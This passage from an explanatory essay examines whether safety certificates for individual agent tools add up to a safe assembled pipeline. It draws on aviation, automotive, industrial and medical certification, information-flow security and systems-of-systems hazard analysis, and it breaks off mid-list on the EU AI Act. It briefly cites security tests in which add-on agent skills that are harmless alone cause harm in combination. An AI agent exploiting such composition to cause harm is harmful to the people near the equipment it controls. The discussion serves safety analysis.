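The calculation is quick only if somebody has already written down the rules and the forbidden outcomes. An analyst who can write the rule "this recipe, scaled 200 times and mixed, overheats" has already found the hazard. When many people have contributed rules, the closure can still reveal a long route to a forbidden outcome that none of them saw. But it cannot supply a missing rule, so analysts still have to identify the hazards separately.

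The framework also treats capabilities as either present or absent, whereas the danger in the reactor depends on a quantity. The run is safe at 1 litre, where the margin is 1.08, but not at 2 litres. To express this, an analyst would have to define a separate capability such as "scale up by 125 times or more", and that threshold applies only to a recipe that began with a margin of 5.

Spera's model also cannot represent a safety device as a capability. Adding a capability can only enlarge the closure, and Spera proves from this that every subset of a safe set is safe. This is often untrue of real equipment. A reactor that is safe with a temperature cut-out may be unsafe without it. An analyst can represent the cut-out by changing the rules instead.

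Many agents can also write and run their own programs, so no finite list of rules describes what they can do. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. To predict whether the agent will cause harm, a checker has to predict whether the harmless program will ever finish. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, the problem is solvable in principle, but Franco and Gershenson prove that it remains intractable in general.

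That result rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every agent, but a checker could still refuse every pipeline it can't analyse, though it would also refuse some safe ones. A laboratory could make such refusals less common by limiting the agent to tools with known behaviour and preventing programs the agent has just written from controlling the robot. The same obstacle would exist for a single tool that runs arbitrary code, so it is separate from the problem of combining tools and adds to it.

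Two of Spera's other results fail on his own three-capability example. The first is that closure gain, the number of capabilities by which the closure grows, is submodular, meaning that an addition never adds more to a larger starting set than to a smaller one. Starting from nothing, u₁ and u₂ each add 1 on their own, so together they should add at most 2, but they add 3 because they also produce f. Spera relies on this claim to prove that an agent that always picks the most useful next capability will achieve at least 63 per cent of the best possible gain, so that proof fails too.

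The other faulty result is a lemma that an agent can safely add a capability only if that capability supplies the one missing input of some rule. But an agent with no capabilities can safely add u₁, even though it lacks two inputs of the only rule in the example. Spera uses this lemma to prove that his method gives a complete account of what an agent can safely acquire.

The theorem about unions depends on neither result, because its proof uses only the definition of closure and the three lines above. The joint rule that makes the proof work also produces the extra gain.

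As evidence that joint rules matter in practice, Spera reports that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks for agents that use several tools contained at least one joint prerequisite. The share was 47.4 per cent in ToolBench and 36.5 per cent in TaskBench. A program inferred the ToolBench prerequisites, and two people who labelled a 10 per cent sample by hand agreed well with each other. Spera acknowledges that the program might systematically overcount or undercount, and the results from two further datasets were still pending.

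A joint prerequisite is usually harmless. In the Paris example, the agent can issue an itinerary only after booking both a flight and a hotel. So the figure suggests that diagrams of one-to-one links misdescribe many ordinary tasks, but it doesn't measure how often tools combine to cause harm. Spera also has a commercial interest in the framework, since he works for the company Minerva CQ and a provisional patent covers the methods. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*. In their security tests, add-on skills for agents could cause harm in combination even when they appeared harmless in isolation.

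### Confidentiality can be lost in the same way

Computer security researchers faced a version of this problem in the 1980s, when they asked whether they could build a confidential system by connecting confidential machines. Such a system has high-level users, who are allowed to see secrets, and low-level users, who are not. A confidentiality requirement called noninterference is met if nothing the high-level users do affects what the low-level users see. For machines that behave partly at random, a generalised version requires that whatever a low-level user sees could have occurred with any high-level input, so the user can't rule out any input.

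The question of whether such properties survive when machines are connected goes back to McCullough's *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), which constructs two machines that each have the generalised property but lose it when connected. McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) explains the example in detail.

Each machine receives high-level messages and replies to each one. A low-level user can also send the command "cancel". If the machine has replied to all its messages by then, it may report "nothing to cancel" or stay silent. The low-level user can't tell from either response whether there have been any high-level messages, because the machine can stay silent whether or not a message is waiting, and it can report "nothing to cancel" after any number of messages, including none.

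When the machines are connected, each one's high-level replies become high-level messages for the other, and the first passes the "cancel" command on to the second. A message that enters the pair circulates for ever, because each machine replies to the other's reply. McLean assumes that transfers between the machines take no time, so when the command passes between them, one machine must be holding the message and cannot report "nothing to cancel". If both machines do report "nothing to cancel", the low-level user can conclude that nobody has sent a high-level message, which is the kind of inference that noninterference should prevent.

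McLean then calculates how much a malicious program on the high-level side could leak. He assumes that a machine with nothing waiting makes the report half the time, and that each machine on its own is fast enough to reply to every message before the command takes effect, so it leaks nothing. Once the machines are connected, the probabilities are as follows.

| What the low-level user sees | No high-level message | A high-level message |
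|---|---|---|
| Neither machine reports | 25% | 50% |
| Only the first reports | 25% | 25% |
| Only the second reports | 25% | 25% |
| Both report | 25% | 0% |

The program can send a 0 by blocking all messages and a 1 by submitting a message. McLean puts the capacity of this channel at about 0.17 bits per symbol, although the table gives a figure closer to 0.16. Either figure works out to about one bit for every six attempts. With ideal coding, the program could pass a 128-bit encryption key through the combined system in about 800 attempts, even though neither machine leaks anything on its own.

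McLean attributes the problem to feedback. A connected pair of machines keeps the generalised property if the first only feeds the second, but may lose it if the second also feeds the first. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives connection without feedback, and found a way to connect systems with feedback that preserves the property.

An agent's pipeline nearly always contains feedback, because even a chain that looks linear returns to the model at every step. If one tool holds patient records and another queries a public database, showing that each tool is confidential by itself is weak evidence that the pipeline is confidential. Removing feedback would not solve the wider problem, though, since the recipe in the reactor example travelled in only one direction.

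Researchers also looked for confidentiality properties that would survive when systems are connected. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness, which a connected system has if every machine in it does. McLean proposes a simpler one, separability, which also survives feedback but applies only to systems in which low-level events can't affect high-level ones. Whether certificates add up therefore depends partly on which property they certify.

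### Which guarantees carry over

Partitioning protects some properties of each part whatever the other parts do. Rushby explains it with the history of aircraft electronics. On older aircraft, the autopilot and the flight management system had separate computers, so a faulty autopilot could send the flight management system bad data but couldn't stop it from calculating. Modern aircraft run many functions on shared computers and networks, and partitioning is meant to protect each function as well as separate computers did. A layer of software stops a program from writing into another program's memory or taking over the processor, and devices on the network limit when each part can transmit. Engineers also use configuration files, which can be many megabytes in size, to specify which functions may communicate.

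Partitioning lets engineers add a part without disturbing the properties of the existing parts. For instance, it would protect the two tools that write to "results.csv" by giving each its own storage. But by itself, partitioning guarantees only that information does not flow where it shouldn't. In Rushby's example, secret data may reach an unclassified network only through a program that removes the sensitive parts. Partitioning ensures that nothing can bypass that program, but someone still has to show that the program removes what it should. Similarly, a laboratory could send every recipe through a heat check before it reaches the robot and use partitioning to close every other route, but the check itself would still have to be correct.

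Some limits on permissions also carry over from the separate tools to the pipeline. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches permissions to each piece of data and lets tools keep or reduce them but never add any, so a summary of a confidential document is no easier to send out than the document itself. This works because each step can follow the rule without information about the others. The scaling tool can't keep the cooling margin above 1 this way, because the margin depends on the recipe, the volume and the vessel together.

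For properties of that kind, engineers have to find the assumptions and check them, and software can help find them. Rushby demonstrates this with a self-checking pair, a common safety device in which two identical processors do the same calculation and a checker shuts the pair down if their answers differ. He used a model checker, an automated tool, to search for any way the pair could deliver a wrong answer without shutting down. Each time it found one, he added an assumption that excluded it and ran the search again. With four assumptions, the tool could verify that the pair works.

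One of the four was the obvious assumption that two faulty processors never give the same wrong answer. Another is easier to miss. The part that distributes the input might send a different wrong value to each processor, and the calculation might turn both into the same result. If the processors round temperatures to the nearest ten degrees, inputs of 41 and 43 both give 40, and the checker will accept this even if the true temperature is 58. Engineers who test the design with a simple stand-in calculation, such as adding 1, will not find this problem, because different inputs then always give different results. They can remove it by having the checker compare the inputs as well. The design still assumes that the distributor never sends the same wrong value to both processors, and users of the device have to judge that for themselves.

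The same search on the reactor pipeline would need a model that includes heat. With such a model, an engineer could derive the condition that the original margin must be above 5.85, and would then know what to measure before the run. If nobody can measure the margin, a monitor that stops the dosing when the vessel warms up offers partial protection. Rushby points out that such devices generally make failures less frequent or less severe by turning a harmful malfunction into a loss of function.

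Component certificates are insufficient for an assembled pipeline, but the assembler still needs them. To work backwards from the reactor to the recipe, an engineer has to know that the scaling tool multiplies by 200 and that the robot doses what the recipe specifies. Testing a part against its own specification also catches ordinary mistakes, such as the wrong units in the Mars Climate Orbiter's ground software. The certificates in the example leave out the conditions under which each tool's output is safe to use. Regulated industries have formal ways of recording such conditions. For the scaling tool, the entry could be as short as "does not check whether the larger volume can be cooled". An agent that read this line would have a reason to ask the chemist about heat before sending the recipe to the robot.

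## How do regulated industries approve parts for systems not yet built?

Makers of aircraft, cars and chemical plants buy many parts from suppliers who don't know exactly where the parts will be used. These industries have therefore had to agree on who writes down a limit like the scaling tool's and who has to act on it. Broadly, the supplier documents the conditions under which an approval holds. The integrator, who combines the parts into a system and is responsible for the result, has to show that the new system meets those conditions.

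### Aircraft computers

Engineers call the shared computers of a modern aircraft integrated modular avionics. In 2005, the aviation standards body RTCA published DO-297, which sets out a way to approve them. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013) explains how manufacturers can use it.

Approval has four stages. The FAA first accepts the modules, such as a processing unit or an operating system, then the applications that run on them, then the complete avionics system on the ground, and finally the system installed in an aircraft. It will not accept a stage until it has accepted everything that stage depends on. The FAA can issue an acceptance letter for a module or an application, which the developer may use again on another aircraft. It issues no such letter for a complete avionics system or its installation,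 so a new aircraft must go through the last two stages even if every component has a letter.

An acceptance letter covers one version of a component and the evidence that this version meets its requirements. It comes with a data sheet that lists the developer's assumptions, the component's limitations, and the work left for the integrator. The data sheet or its cover letter must also define the usage domain, the conditions of use for which the evidence holds. The next manufacturer can then use the component without a detailed review of the old evidence if the component is unchanged, the new use is within the limits, and the FAA has no specific concerns.

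The FAA interprets "unchanged" strictly, so any revision invalidates the letter. Software that moves to a different processor from the same family does not automatically count as running on the same hardware. A component that passed its vibration tests for an aeroplane may face stronger vibration in a helicopter, so the integrator has to justify every difference in test conditions or repeat the test. The FAA can also cancel a letter if it learns that the developer worked from wrong or incomplete requirements that could reduce safety. A letter for Ariane 5's inertial unit could have been cancelled on these grounds, because the unit's specification left out the rocket's trajectory.

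Versions can conflict even when the FAA has accepted each one, and the FAA warns that it will not approve some combinations for flight. The company applying for the aircraft's certificate is responsible for tracking them. The FAA strongly recommends an automatic onboard check that compares the installed versions and prevents departure if the combination isn't valid.

The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), also known as AC 20-148, offers a similar letter for software such as operating systems and communication protocols. For each objective of DO-178B, the aviation software standard, the developer states whether the component meets it fully, partly or not at all, on what assumptions, and what the integrator still has to do. The developer can't claim full credit for an objective if the integrator has any work left on it, even if the developer has specified that work exactly. The integrator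 has to confirm the assumptions and check timing, memory use and the connections with other software on the actual aircraft computer. The letter has to emphasise that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other.

The circular also covers functions that a component needed in its first aircraft but won't need in the next. Both the developer and the integrator have to consider how to deactivate them. Ariane 5's alignment routine was this kind of function, and nobody deactivated it.

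Airlines may discover a problem years later, so the developer must keep a list of everyone who uses the component, and integrators must report in-service problems to the developer and the FAA. Without the list, other manufacturers using the same software might never learn of a fault found on one aircraft type.

The paperwork seems to have limited the scheme's early appeal. Almost five years after the circular came out, Jeppesen (2009), a supplier of flight charts, announced an acceptance letter for its chart software and described the letter as only the second the FAA had issued. That count is the company's own and doesn't cover later years. But the circular acknowledges that the first applicant will probably spend extra resources to make a component reusable, while later users get most of the benefit.

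### The Boeing 737 MAX

Approval in stages depends on someone examining the finished function at the end. No one did this for MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, a program that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. False sensor readings activated it repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

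The FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from NASA and aviation authorities around the world. In its October 2019 report, the panel found that the certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. MCAS moved the aircraft's horizontal tail, using equipment that earlier 737s also had. During development, Boeing extended it to low-speed flight and raised the most it could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The panel also found that the safety assessments had not consistently kept up with design changes, and that nobody had adequately validated the design's assumptions.

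One assumption was that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and quickly counteract it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by reproducing only the movement. A false sensor reading would also have set off several other alarms, and the pilots on the two flights had to deal with these and the movement at the same time.

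The 737 MAX accidents are weak evidence against whole-aircraft review, because MCAS never properly went through one. But they show that a final review offers little protection when reviewers see a function only in pieces or rely on a description written before a major change.

### Cars

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety, allows a supplier to develop a part without any particular vehicle in mind. The term for such a part is a "safety element out of context". Conmy and Bate explain in *Assuring Safety for Component Based Software Engineering* that DO-297 instead requires developers who expect to reuse a component to describe its limits and assumptions while building it for a first aircraft.

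A supplier normally learns from the car project what a part must do for safety and what will surround it. Without a project, the supplier has to assume this information, then develop and test the part on that basis. The integrator later has to establish that the assumptions are valid in the real vehicle. If they are not, the integrator has to analyse the consequences, according to *Certify the Uncertified* (2022). *Certify the Uncertified* considers whether a program that divides one processor among several systems could qualify as a part developed this way.

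*Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, explains that an element out of context can be part of an "item" but never a whole one. The standard defines an item as at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator that together provide a function of the vehicle. A supplier could develop an operating system for a braking computer out of context, but not the braking function itself.

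In *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, Graydon and Bate give the example of a program that estimates how much fuel a heavy vehicle has left. The program has no mass or energy to cause harm directly, but a wrong estimate could mislead a driver into running out of fuel, and some large vehicles are hard to control when the engine loses power. The supplier can't be sure which vehicles will use the program, so Graydon and Bate call its documented safety properties "guesses about what might be required".

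They also argue that no supplier can reliably list every assumption its software depends on. Besides checking the documented assumptions, an integrator therefore has to do its own safety analysis of the vehicle and look for anything in the new surroundings that undermines the old evidence. Šljivo and colleagues found no guidance in ISO 26262 on how to capture and validate assumptions systematically, and Conmy and Bate found none on how to resolve a mismatch.

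ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so carmakers use a newer standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when a function works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains that a supplier can also use this standard for a part developed out of context. The supplier documents the part's insufficiencies, the conditions that trigger them, and the assumptions about its use, which the carmaker then checks for the whole vehicle. The standard would suit the scaling tool from the reactor example, whose insufficiency is that it doesn't account for heat and whose triggering condition is a large increase in the volume of a heat-producing reaction.

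### Industrial control

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, requires a part to come with a safety manual containing the information an integrator needs to use it safely. It does not require a certificate. According to the 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), anyone can issue a certificate, with or without good evidence, and it may cover only a few clauses of the standard.

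The manual is necessary because the manufacturer knows how the part can fail, while the integrator knows the rest of the safety system, the process it protects, the site's temperature and other conditions, and how often staff can test the equipment. The 61508 Association advises integrators to read the manual carefully even when the part has a certificate, because the certificate's figures may describe only the best case.

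The standard rates safety functions on a scale of safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A certificate may give the highest level at which a part can be used, but the level actually achieved belongs to the whole function. Suppose that a sensor, a controller and a valve together shut off the flow into a tank when the pressure gets too high. For a function that the plant rarely needs, SIL 2 requires an average probability of dangerous failure below 0.01 each time it is needed. With invented but ordinary figures, and assuming that the parts fail independently, the calculation is:

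| Part | Probability of dangerous failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.004 |
| Controller | 0.002 |
| Valve | 0.006 |
| Whole function | about 0.012 |

Each part is within the limit for SIL 2, but the function needs all three to work, so their failure probabilities add up and the function reaches only SIL 1. The sum is a useful check, but it covers only failures of the parts. It would be the same if somebody had set the controller to close the valve at the wrong pressure.

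### Medical devices at the bedside

Hospitals are the closest parallel to an assembled pipeline because the devices around a bed may first come together when a nurse connects them to a patient. An aircraft has a manufacturer that can act as integrator.

A standard example in research on connected medical devices is pain relief after surgery. The patient presses a button, and an infusion pump delivers a dose of an opioid. Too much of the drug can slow the patient's breathing fatally. A pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen through the skin, may detect the danger while the pump keeps delivering the drug. Connecting the two so that a low reading stops the pump is an obvious improvement.

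The connection needs its own hazard analysis. If the clip slips off the patient's finger, the pump has to respond to a missing reading. If the patient is receiving extra oxygen, the reading may stay normal for some time while breathing slows. Delays also add up. As an invented example, suppose the pump has to stop within 30 seconds of a dangerous fall in oxygen. The oximeter averages its readings and may take 20 seconds to report the fall, the network may take 5 seconds to pass this on, and the pump may take 10 seconds to stop. All three devices could meet their specifications and the pump would still stop 5 seconds too late.

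The network could also fail just when the oximeter has to send a stop command. A safer design lets the pump run only while it keeps receiving permission signals, each of which expires after a few seconds. Like the weighted arm of the railway semaphore, the pump then stops if the connection breaks. But if it stops every time a clip comes loose, the patient is left in pain, and staff may disconnect the system when this happens too often. Someone with clinical knowledge has to choose between these risks, and neither manufacturer can make that choice from its own specification.

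A regulator could approve each pair of devices as a single product. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n devices, so 20 devices form 190 pairs, and adding one more device creates another 20. Checking every pair could still miss hazards, because three devices can be unsafe together even when each pair is safe, as the reactor example showed. Twenty devices form 1,140 groups of three.

The alternative is to approve each device against a common platform. The platform passes data between the devices and runs a clinical application, such as the one that stops the pump. The application's developer specifies what kind of oximeter and pump it needs and analyses the hazards with devices of that kind. Each device's manufacturer shows that its product meets the specification, and the platform's developer shows that messages arrive on time. Twenty devices need 20 approvals, plus one for the platform and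 one for each application. Adding another device requires only one more approval.

This is assume-guarantee reasoning with an ideal partner, and it has the same weakness, which is that it works only if the description includes everything that matters for safety. If the description specifies only "oxygen saturation, in per cent", an oximeter that takes 5 seconds to report a drop and one that takes 20 will both satisfy it.

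### What regulators adopted, and what stalled

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has long worked on this problem. Its timeline begins in 2004 and includes its recognition of a set of standards for connected devices. ASTM F2761, a standard published in 2009, describes a platform of the kind above, called the integrated clinical environment.

The FDA's main document, *Design Considerations and Pre-market Submission Recommendations for Interoperable Medical Devices* (2017), is not binding. It defines interoperability as the ability of two or more products to exchange information and use it, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2017). This is stricter than requiring data formats to match. The guidance recommends that manufacturers consider a device's purpose, anticipated users and risks, and includes recommendations on testing and labelling, according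 to Today's Medical Developments' *FDA final guidance for interoperable medical devices*.

The guidance encourages manufacturers to follow published standards but lets them design their own interfaces. Schaffer (2017) reported that Bakul Patel, then the FDA's associate director for digital health, argued that making interface requirements openly available would reduce problems and misuse whichever they chose. Openness helps a careful integrator find out how long an oximeter takes to report a fall in blood oxygen, but the hospital still needs someone to do the integration.

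Approval of separate, interchangeable devices has gone furthest in diabetes care. In 2018 and 2019 the FDA created categories for glucose monitors, insulin pumps and dosing software that are meant to work with compatible products from other companies. Each category has its own requirements, so a company can seek approval for a pump without submitting the whole system again. But manufacturers support only particular combinations, so patients can't connect every monitor to every pump.

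Progress on a general bedside platform has been much slower. Despite the published standard, a system that accepts any approved pump and any approved oximeter has not become ordinary hospital equipment. One likely reason is that the task is so broad. Diabetes devices share a single purpose, so regulators can specify how accurate a glucose reading must be to calculate an insulin dose. A general platform would need such specifications for uses that nobody has listed yet, and so would a catalogue of 2,700 scientific tools.

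### What a catalogue of tools provides

The schemes for aircraft, cars and industry share four requirements that tool catalogues for agents usually lack or only partly include. The table compares these requirements with their nearest equivalents in the ToolUniverse and MCP documentation.

| Requirement | Example from a regulated industry | Nearest equivalent for agents' tools |
|---|---|---|
| A stated context of use | The usage domain and assumptions on an FAA data sheet | A plain-language description of the tool and a schema for its inputs |
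| Change control | Any revision invalidates the acceptance letter | Numbered, archived releases of ToolUniverse |
| A final review of the whole system | Acceptance of the avionics installed in the aircraft | Expert review of ready-made research skills; a person's chance to refuse an MCP call |
| A named integrator | The applicant for the aircraft's certificate | By default, whoever runs the agent |

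ToolUniverse comes close to the first requirement, because every tool must state its intended use and input constraints. Gao and colleagues also describe a module that tests tools and rewrites their descriptions to match the observed behaviour. Such tests could confirm that the scaling tool multiplies correctly, but they would not reveal that it is unsafe for some reactions, because it behaves the same way for all of them. Even if the tool's author adds a warning to the description, an agent may ignore it, whereas an aviation integrator must show that each assumption holds.

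A laboratory can record which numbered release of ToolUniverse it used, and optional logging can record each call and its inputs. But many tools send requests to external databases or models, which their owners can change without a new release of ToolUniverse. Under the FAA's rule, a revised prediction model would need a new letter even if the tool that calls it stayed the same. An MCP server may also change a tool's description after someone has reviewed it.

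The closest thing to a whole-system review is the admission process for research skills. Gao and colleagues require tests and expert review for the ready-made workflows that outsiders contribute, as they do for single tools, but a chain that an agent invents for one job skips this process. A person may be able to refuse each call, but the extraction, the multiplication and the dosing in the reactor pipeline each look reasonable alone. Someone who sees them one call at a time is in a similar position to the FAA's reviewers with MCAS.

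Demanding all this for a literature search would be excessive, because a mistake does little harm and a researcher can repeat the work. The requirements are much easier to justify when a pipeline controls equipment or when someone will act on its result without checking it. Even then, a laboratory could start with the less burdensome parts of these schemes, such as a written list of assumptions for each tool that can reach the robot and a rule that any such tool must be checked again after a change.

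An integrator's checks are still necessary. An agent could do much of this work, including comparing one tool's assumptions with another tool's output, but it can't take responsibility for the result as the applicant for an aircraft certificate does. In the reactor example, that responsibility could fall to the chemist who typed the request, the laboratory that owns the robot, the company that supplied the agent, or the makers of the three tools. Each could reasonably have expected one of the others to think about heat.

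## Who answers for a pipeline whose tools have separate owners?

In the reactor example, the makers of the three tools had no authority over one another, and the chemist had none over them. Engineers in defence and telecommunications have long had to connect large systems that are run independently like this, and they call the result a system of systems.

Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, set two conditions for calling something a system of systems. The parts must be able to do useful work when separated from the whole, which he called operational independence. Their owners must also keep running them for the owners' own purposes while they belong to the whole, which he called managerial independence. An air defence network meets both conditions if its radars and missile batteries have separate owners and can operate alone. A single missile does not, however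 complicated, because its motor and sensor have no independent use.

Later accounts often list five characteristics. IEEE's *Systems Of Systems*, for example, adds evolutionary development, emergent behaviour and geographic distribution. Maier considered geographic distribution a poor test. If one command buys and runs an air defence system, engineers can design it in much the same way whether it fits on one ship or covers hundreds of square miles. Their job changes much more when no single authority controls all the parts.

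### How much authority anyone has

Maier described three types of system of systems. In a directed system, such as most air defence networks, a central body runs the parts for a common purpose. In a collaborative system, such as the Internet, the owners cooperate voluntarily, and the body that publishes the standards cannot enforce them. A virtual system, such as the World Wide Web, has no central authority and no agreed purpose. Engineers have since added a fourth type, the acknowledged system, in which the whole has recognised objectives but its managers have only limited authority over the parts.

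A company's fixed pipeline is a directed system if the company controls the tools. The owner of a directed system may have the authority and money to require changes in its parts, according to *Architecting Approaches for Systems of Systems* in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers. If the tools have no use outside the pipeline, Maier would not call the pipeline a system of systems.

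A laboratory that gives its agent a list of approved tools has something like an acknowledged system. The laboratory can remove an outside database from the list, but it cannot stop the database's owner from changing the record format.

When a user's agent chooses tools from a public catalogue, the pipeline comes closest to the virtual type. The tools' owners do not know it exists. The catalogue is more like a collaborative system, because contributors adopt its format voluntarily and its managers can refuse a tool, much as large Internet providers can refuse traffic from a network that ignores the standards.

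Maier warned that people who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one have less control than they believe. He placed the International Space Station between the categories. It needed a Russian component to stay in orbit, but the organisation in charge of the station had limited influence over when, or even whether, the Russian space agency would deliver it. A laboratory would make a similar mistake if it treated a tested pipeline as fixed when another organisation owned one of the models.

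The comparison with Maier's systems is weaker in other ways. Many scientific tools are plain functions, and once a laboratory has downloaded a program that multiplies quantities, nobody manages that copy independently. Maier's systems also last for years, so their owners have time to negotiate standards and learn how the whole behaves. Those owners choose to take part and can later leave, whereas whoever wrote the scaling tool never chose to join a pipeline that may exist for ten minutes. Maier's concept fits best where a tool is a hosted database, a hosted model or a shared instrument, because its owner can change it while others depend on it.

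### Redmond's classes of hazard

Redmond's 2007 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique*, classified the hazards of such systems. Some belong to a single system and would exist without the other systems. Redmond called the rest emergent, because no single system accounts for them, and divided them into the other five classes below. The pipeline examples are invented.

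| Class | How the hazard arises | Example in a pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Single-system | One system can cause it alone | The robot's dosing valve leaks |
| Interface | A failure in one system passes through a defined connection and causes harm in another | A thermometer keeps sending its last reading, so the controller keeps heating |
| Proximity | One system affects another without a defined connection | A shaker vibrates the bench, and the balance beside it reports the wrong weight |
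| Resource | Systems need more of a shared resource than there is, or claim the same part of it | Two reactors share a chiller that can cool either one but not both |
| Reconfiguration | The set of connected systems changes | The agent switches to another control tool, which has no record that the reactor is in maintenance mode |
| Interoperability | One system interprets a message differently from what the sender intended | One tool numbers the wells of a sample plate by row and another by column |

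Redmond's example of an interoperability hazard is two systems that use different coordinates. Zero degrees may mean true north in one and magnetic north or due east in the other, so a missile can go the wrong way even if neither system fails.

In his reconfiguration example, from missile defence, one command centre puts an interceptor into a maintenance state, and a second centre then takes control without learning this and tries to launch it. Both centres might work safely if control never passed between them. Reconfiguration hazards deserve particular attention in assembled pipelines because agents can replace one tool with another in the middle of a task. Testing the pipeline with each control tool separately could miss the hazard, because it exists only during and shortly after the switch.

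The overheated reactor fits Redmond's broad category of emergent hazards, but it does not fit neatly into any of the narrower classes. It was not an interface hazard, because no tool failed or performed below its specification. An analyst could call it an interoperability hazard because the original recipe was meant for 10 mL, but that stretches the definition, since the robot interpreted the scaled recipe exactly as written. The narrower classes are useful prompts, but an analyst who checked only those might approve the pipeline.

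Redmond also argued that connecting systems creates new ways for existing kinds of accident to happen but no new kinds, because the connection adds no new source of energy. For example, a destroyer can fire at the wrong target by itself. If it starts taking target data from an aircraft, errors in that data become another possible cause. If so, a practical first step is to list the tools that can do physical damage and then ask what could reach them.

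However, it does not cover every loss. The two machines in McLean's example leaked a secret that neither could leak alone, without any release of energy. A false scientific result can also do harm without releasing energy.

Every combination of systems has its own hazards, and Redmond concluded that a hazard analysis of a system of systems is unlikely to be complete. Someone with suitable authority therefore has to accept the remaining risk, knowing that the list of hazards probably has gaps. An assembled pipeline is often a new combination and may have nobody with that authority.

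### Systems that nobody designed

*Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021), written for the Engineering X programme, distinguishes designed systems from ad hoc ones, which form when parts that people had considered unrelated begin to interact. Traditional safety engineering relies on a clearly defined system boundary, which an ad hoc system may not have.

The framework has three layers. Governance covers laws and standards, management covers the organisations that build and run a system, and the task and technical layer covers the equipment and the people who use it. The framework traces how complexity in these layers can make the whole system fail, and lists controls for use during design or operation. It names "no single owner" as one cause of complexity. The consequences include gaps in accountability and risks that pass from one party to another without anyone noticing.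 In the reactor example, a technician at the bench would bear a risk that none of the toolmakers had considered.

McDermid and colleagues called for new methods, especially ones that can analyse ad hoc systems quickly. They described the framework as a first version, not yet mature enough to support every kind of analysis they wanted.

An assembled pipeline falls between their two categories. Nobody designed the whole pipeline in advance, but it did not form by accident, because an agent chose each connection for a purpose. Responsibility is easier to assign here than in a system that grows unnoticed, because someone can examine the pipeline before the robot moves.

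Rae and Alexander (2011), in *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?*, argued for judging the system-of-systems concept by its practical usefulness. They took seriously other researchers' objection that all safety analysis should consider people and organisations as well as equipment, so systems of systems need no separate methods.

Rae and Alexander partly disagreed. They identified circumstances in which existing methods, including those made for analysing people and technology together, are unreliable at finding certain hazards. But these circumstances arise in only some of what engineers call systems of systems. Rae and Alexander warned that using new techniques everywhere would be counterproductive, and recommended investing cautiously and measuring the costs and benefits carefully.

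Their caution seems right for scientific pipelines. Calling a chain of downloaded functions a system of systems would not have revealed the missing heat calculation, and a chemist with an ordinary checklist might have found it sooner. The concept is more useful for working out who can require a change and who has to accept the risk. *The "rise of the machine"* (German, Mitchell and Brownsword, 2017) lists risk ownership and conflicting legislation among the problems of systems of systems, and argues that adding up the safety arguments for the parts does not solve them.

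### Who has the control and the knowledge?

McDermid and colleagues use the term "duty holder" for a person or role responsible for a risk. Responsibility means a duty to reduce the risk, while accountability means having to justify what one did about it. They add that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it and understood its likely consequences.

In the reactor example, different parties have different parts of the necessary control and knowledge:

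| Party | What it controls | What it could know before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Tool author | The tool and its description | That larger volumes can be harder to cool, but not who will use the tool or for which reaction |
| Catalogue | Which tools it lists and what each entry must contain | Which tools can operate equipment |
| Model provider | The model's general behaviour | That agents may control laboratory equipment, but not the details of this reactor |
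| Assembler | The choice and order of the tools | The recipe, the volume and the full chain |
| Institution | The robot and access to the room | The vessel's cooling capacity and who works near it |

Calculating the cooling margin requires information from the last two rows. The assembler knows what will go into the vessel, and the institution knows what the vessel can handle. If the chemist runs the robot for the institution, one person may know both. The extractor's author and the model's provider normally wouldn't know enough to do the calculation.

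Responsibility for assembling the pipeline is complicated because the agent chose the tools but only the chemist can answer for them, and the chemist may have typed a single sentence and never seen the chain of tools. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that it may be inappropriate to blame someone who was formally accountable but not morally responsible. An institution that wants the chemist to answer for the run therefore has to ensure that the chemist can see, understand and stop the chain.

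Tool authors and catalogues can still make this easier. Maier argued that when a system's parts have independent owners, the system's designers have the most influence over the connections between the parts. A catalogue influences those connections through its rules for tool entries. Maier also argued that voluntary cooperation needs incentives. A tool author might write a better description if laboratories refused to connect poorly described tools to their robots.

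### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act assigns some of these duties. The think tank CERRE (2025) describes three layers of responsibility: the providers of general-purpose models, the providers of AI systems, and the deployers or other operators that use those systems. In its published answers about the Act, the European Commission says that AI agents are not a separate category and that the existing rules for models and systems apply to them, but it describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

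The Act comes closest to imposing an integrator's duty in its rules for high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include those for certain uses in eight listed areas, such as employment and law enforcement, and some that are part of regulated products. Their providers must, among other things, have a risk management system, keep logs and arrange human oversight.

Article 25 determines who becomes the provider when a system changes hands or purpose. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, another party takes on the provider's duties in three situations:

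- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
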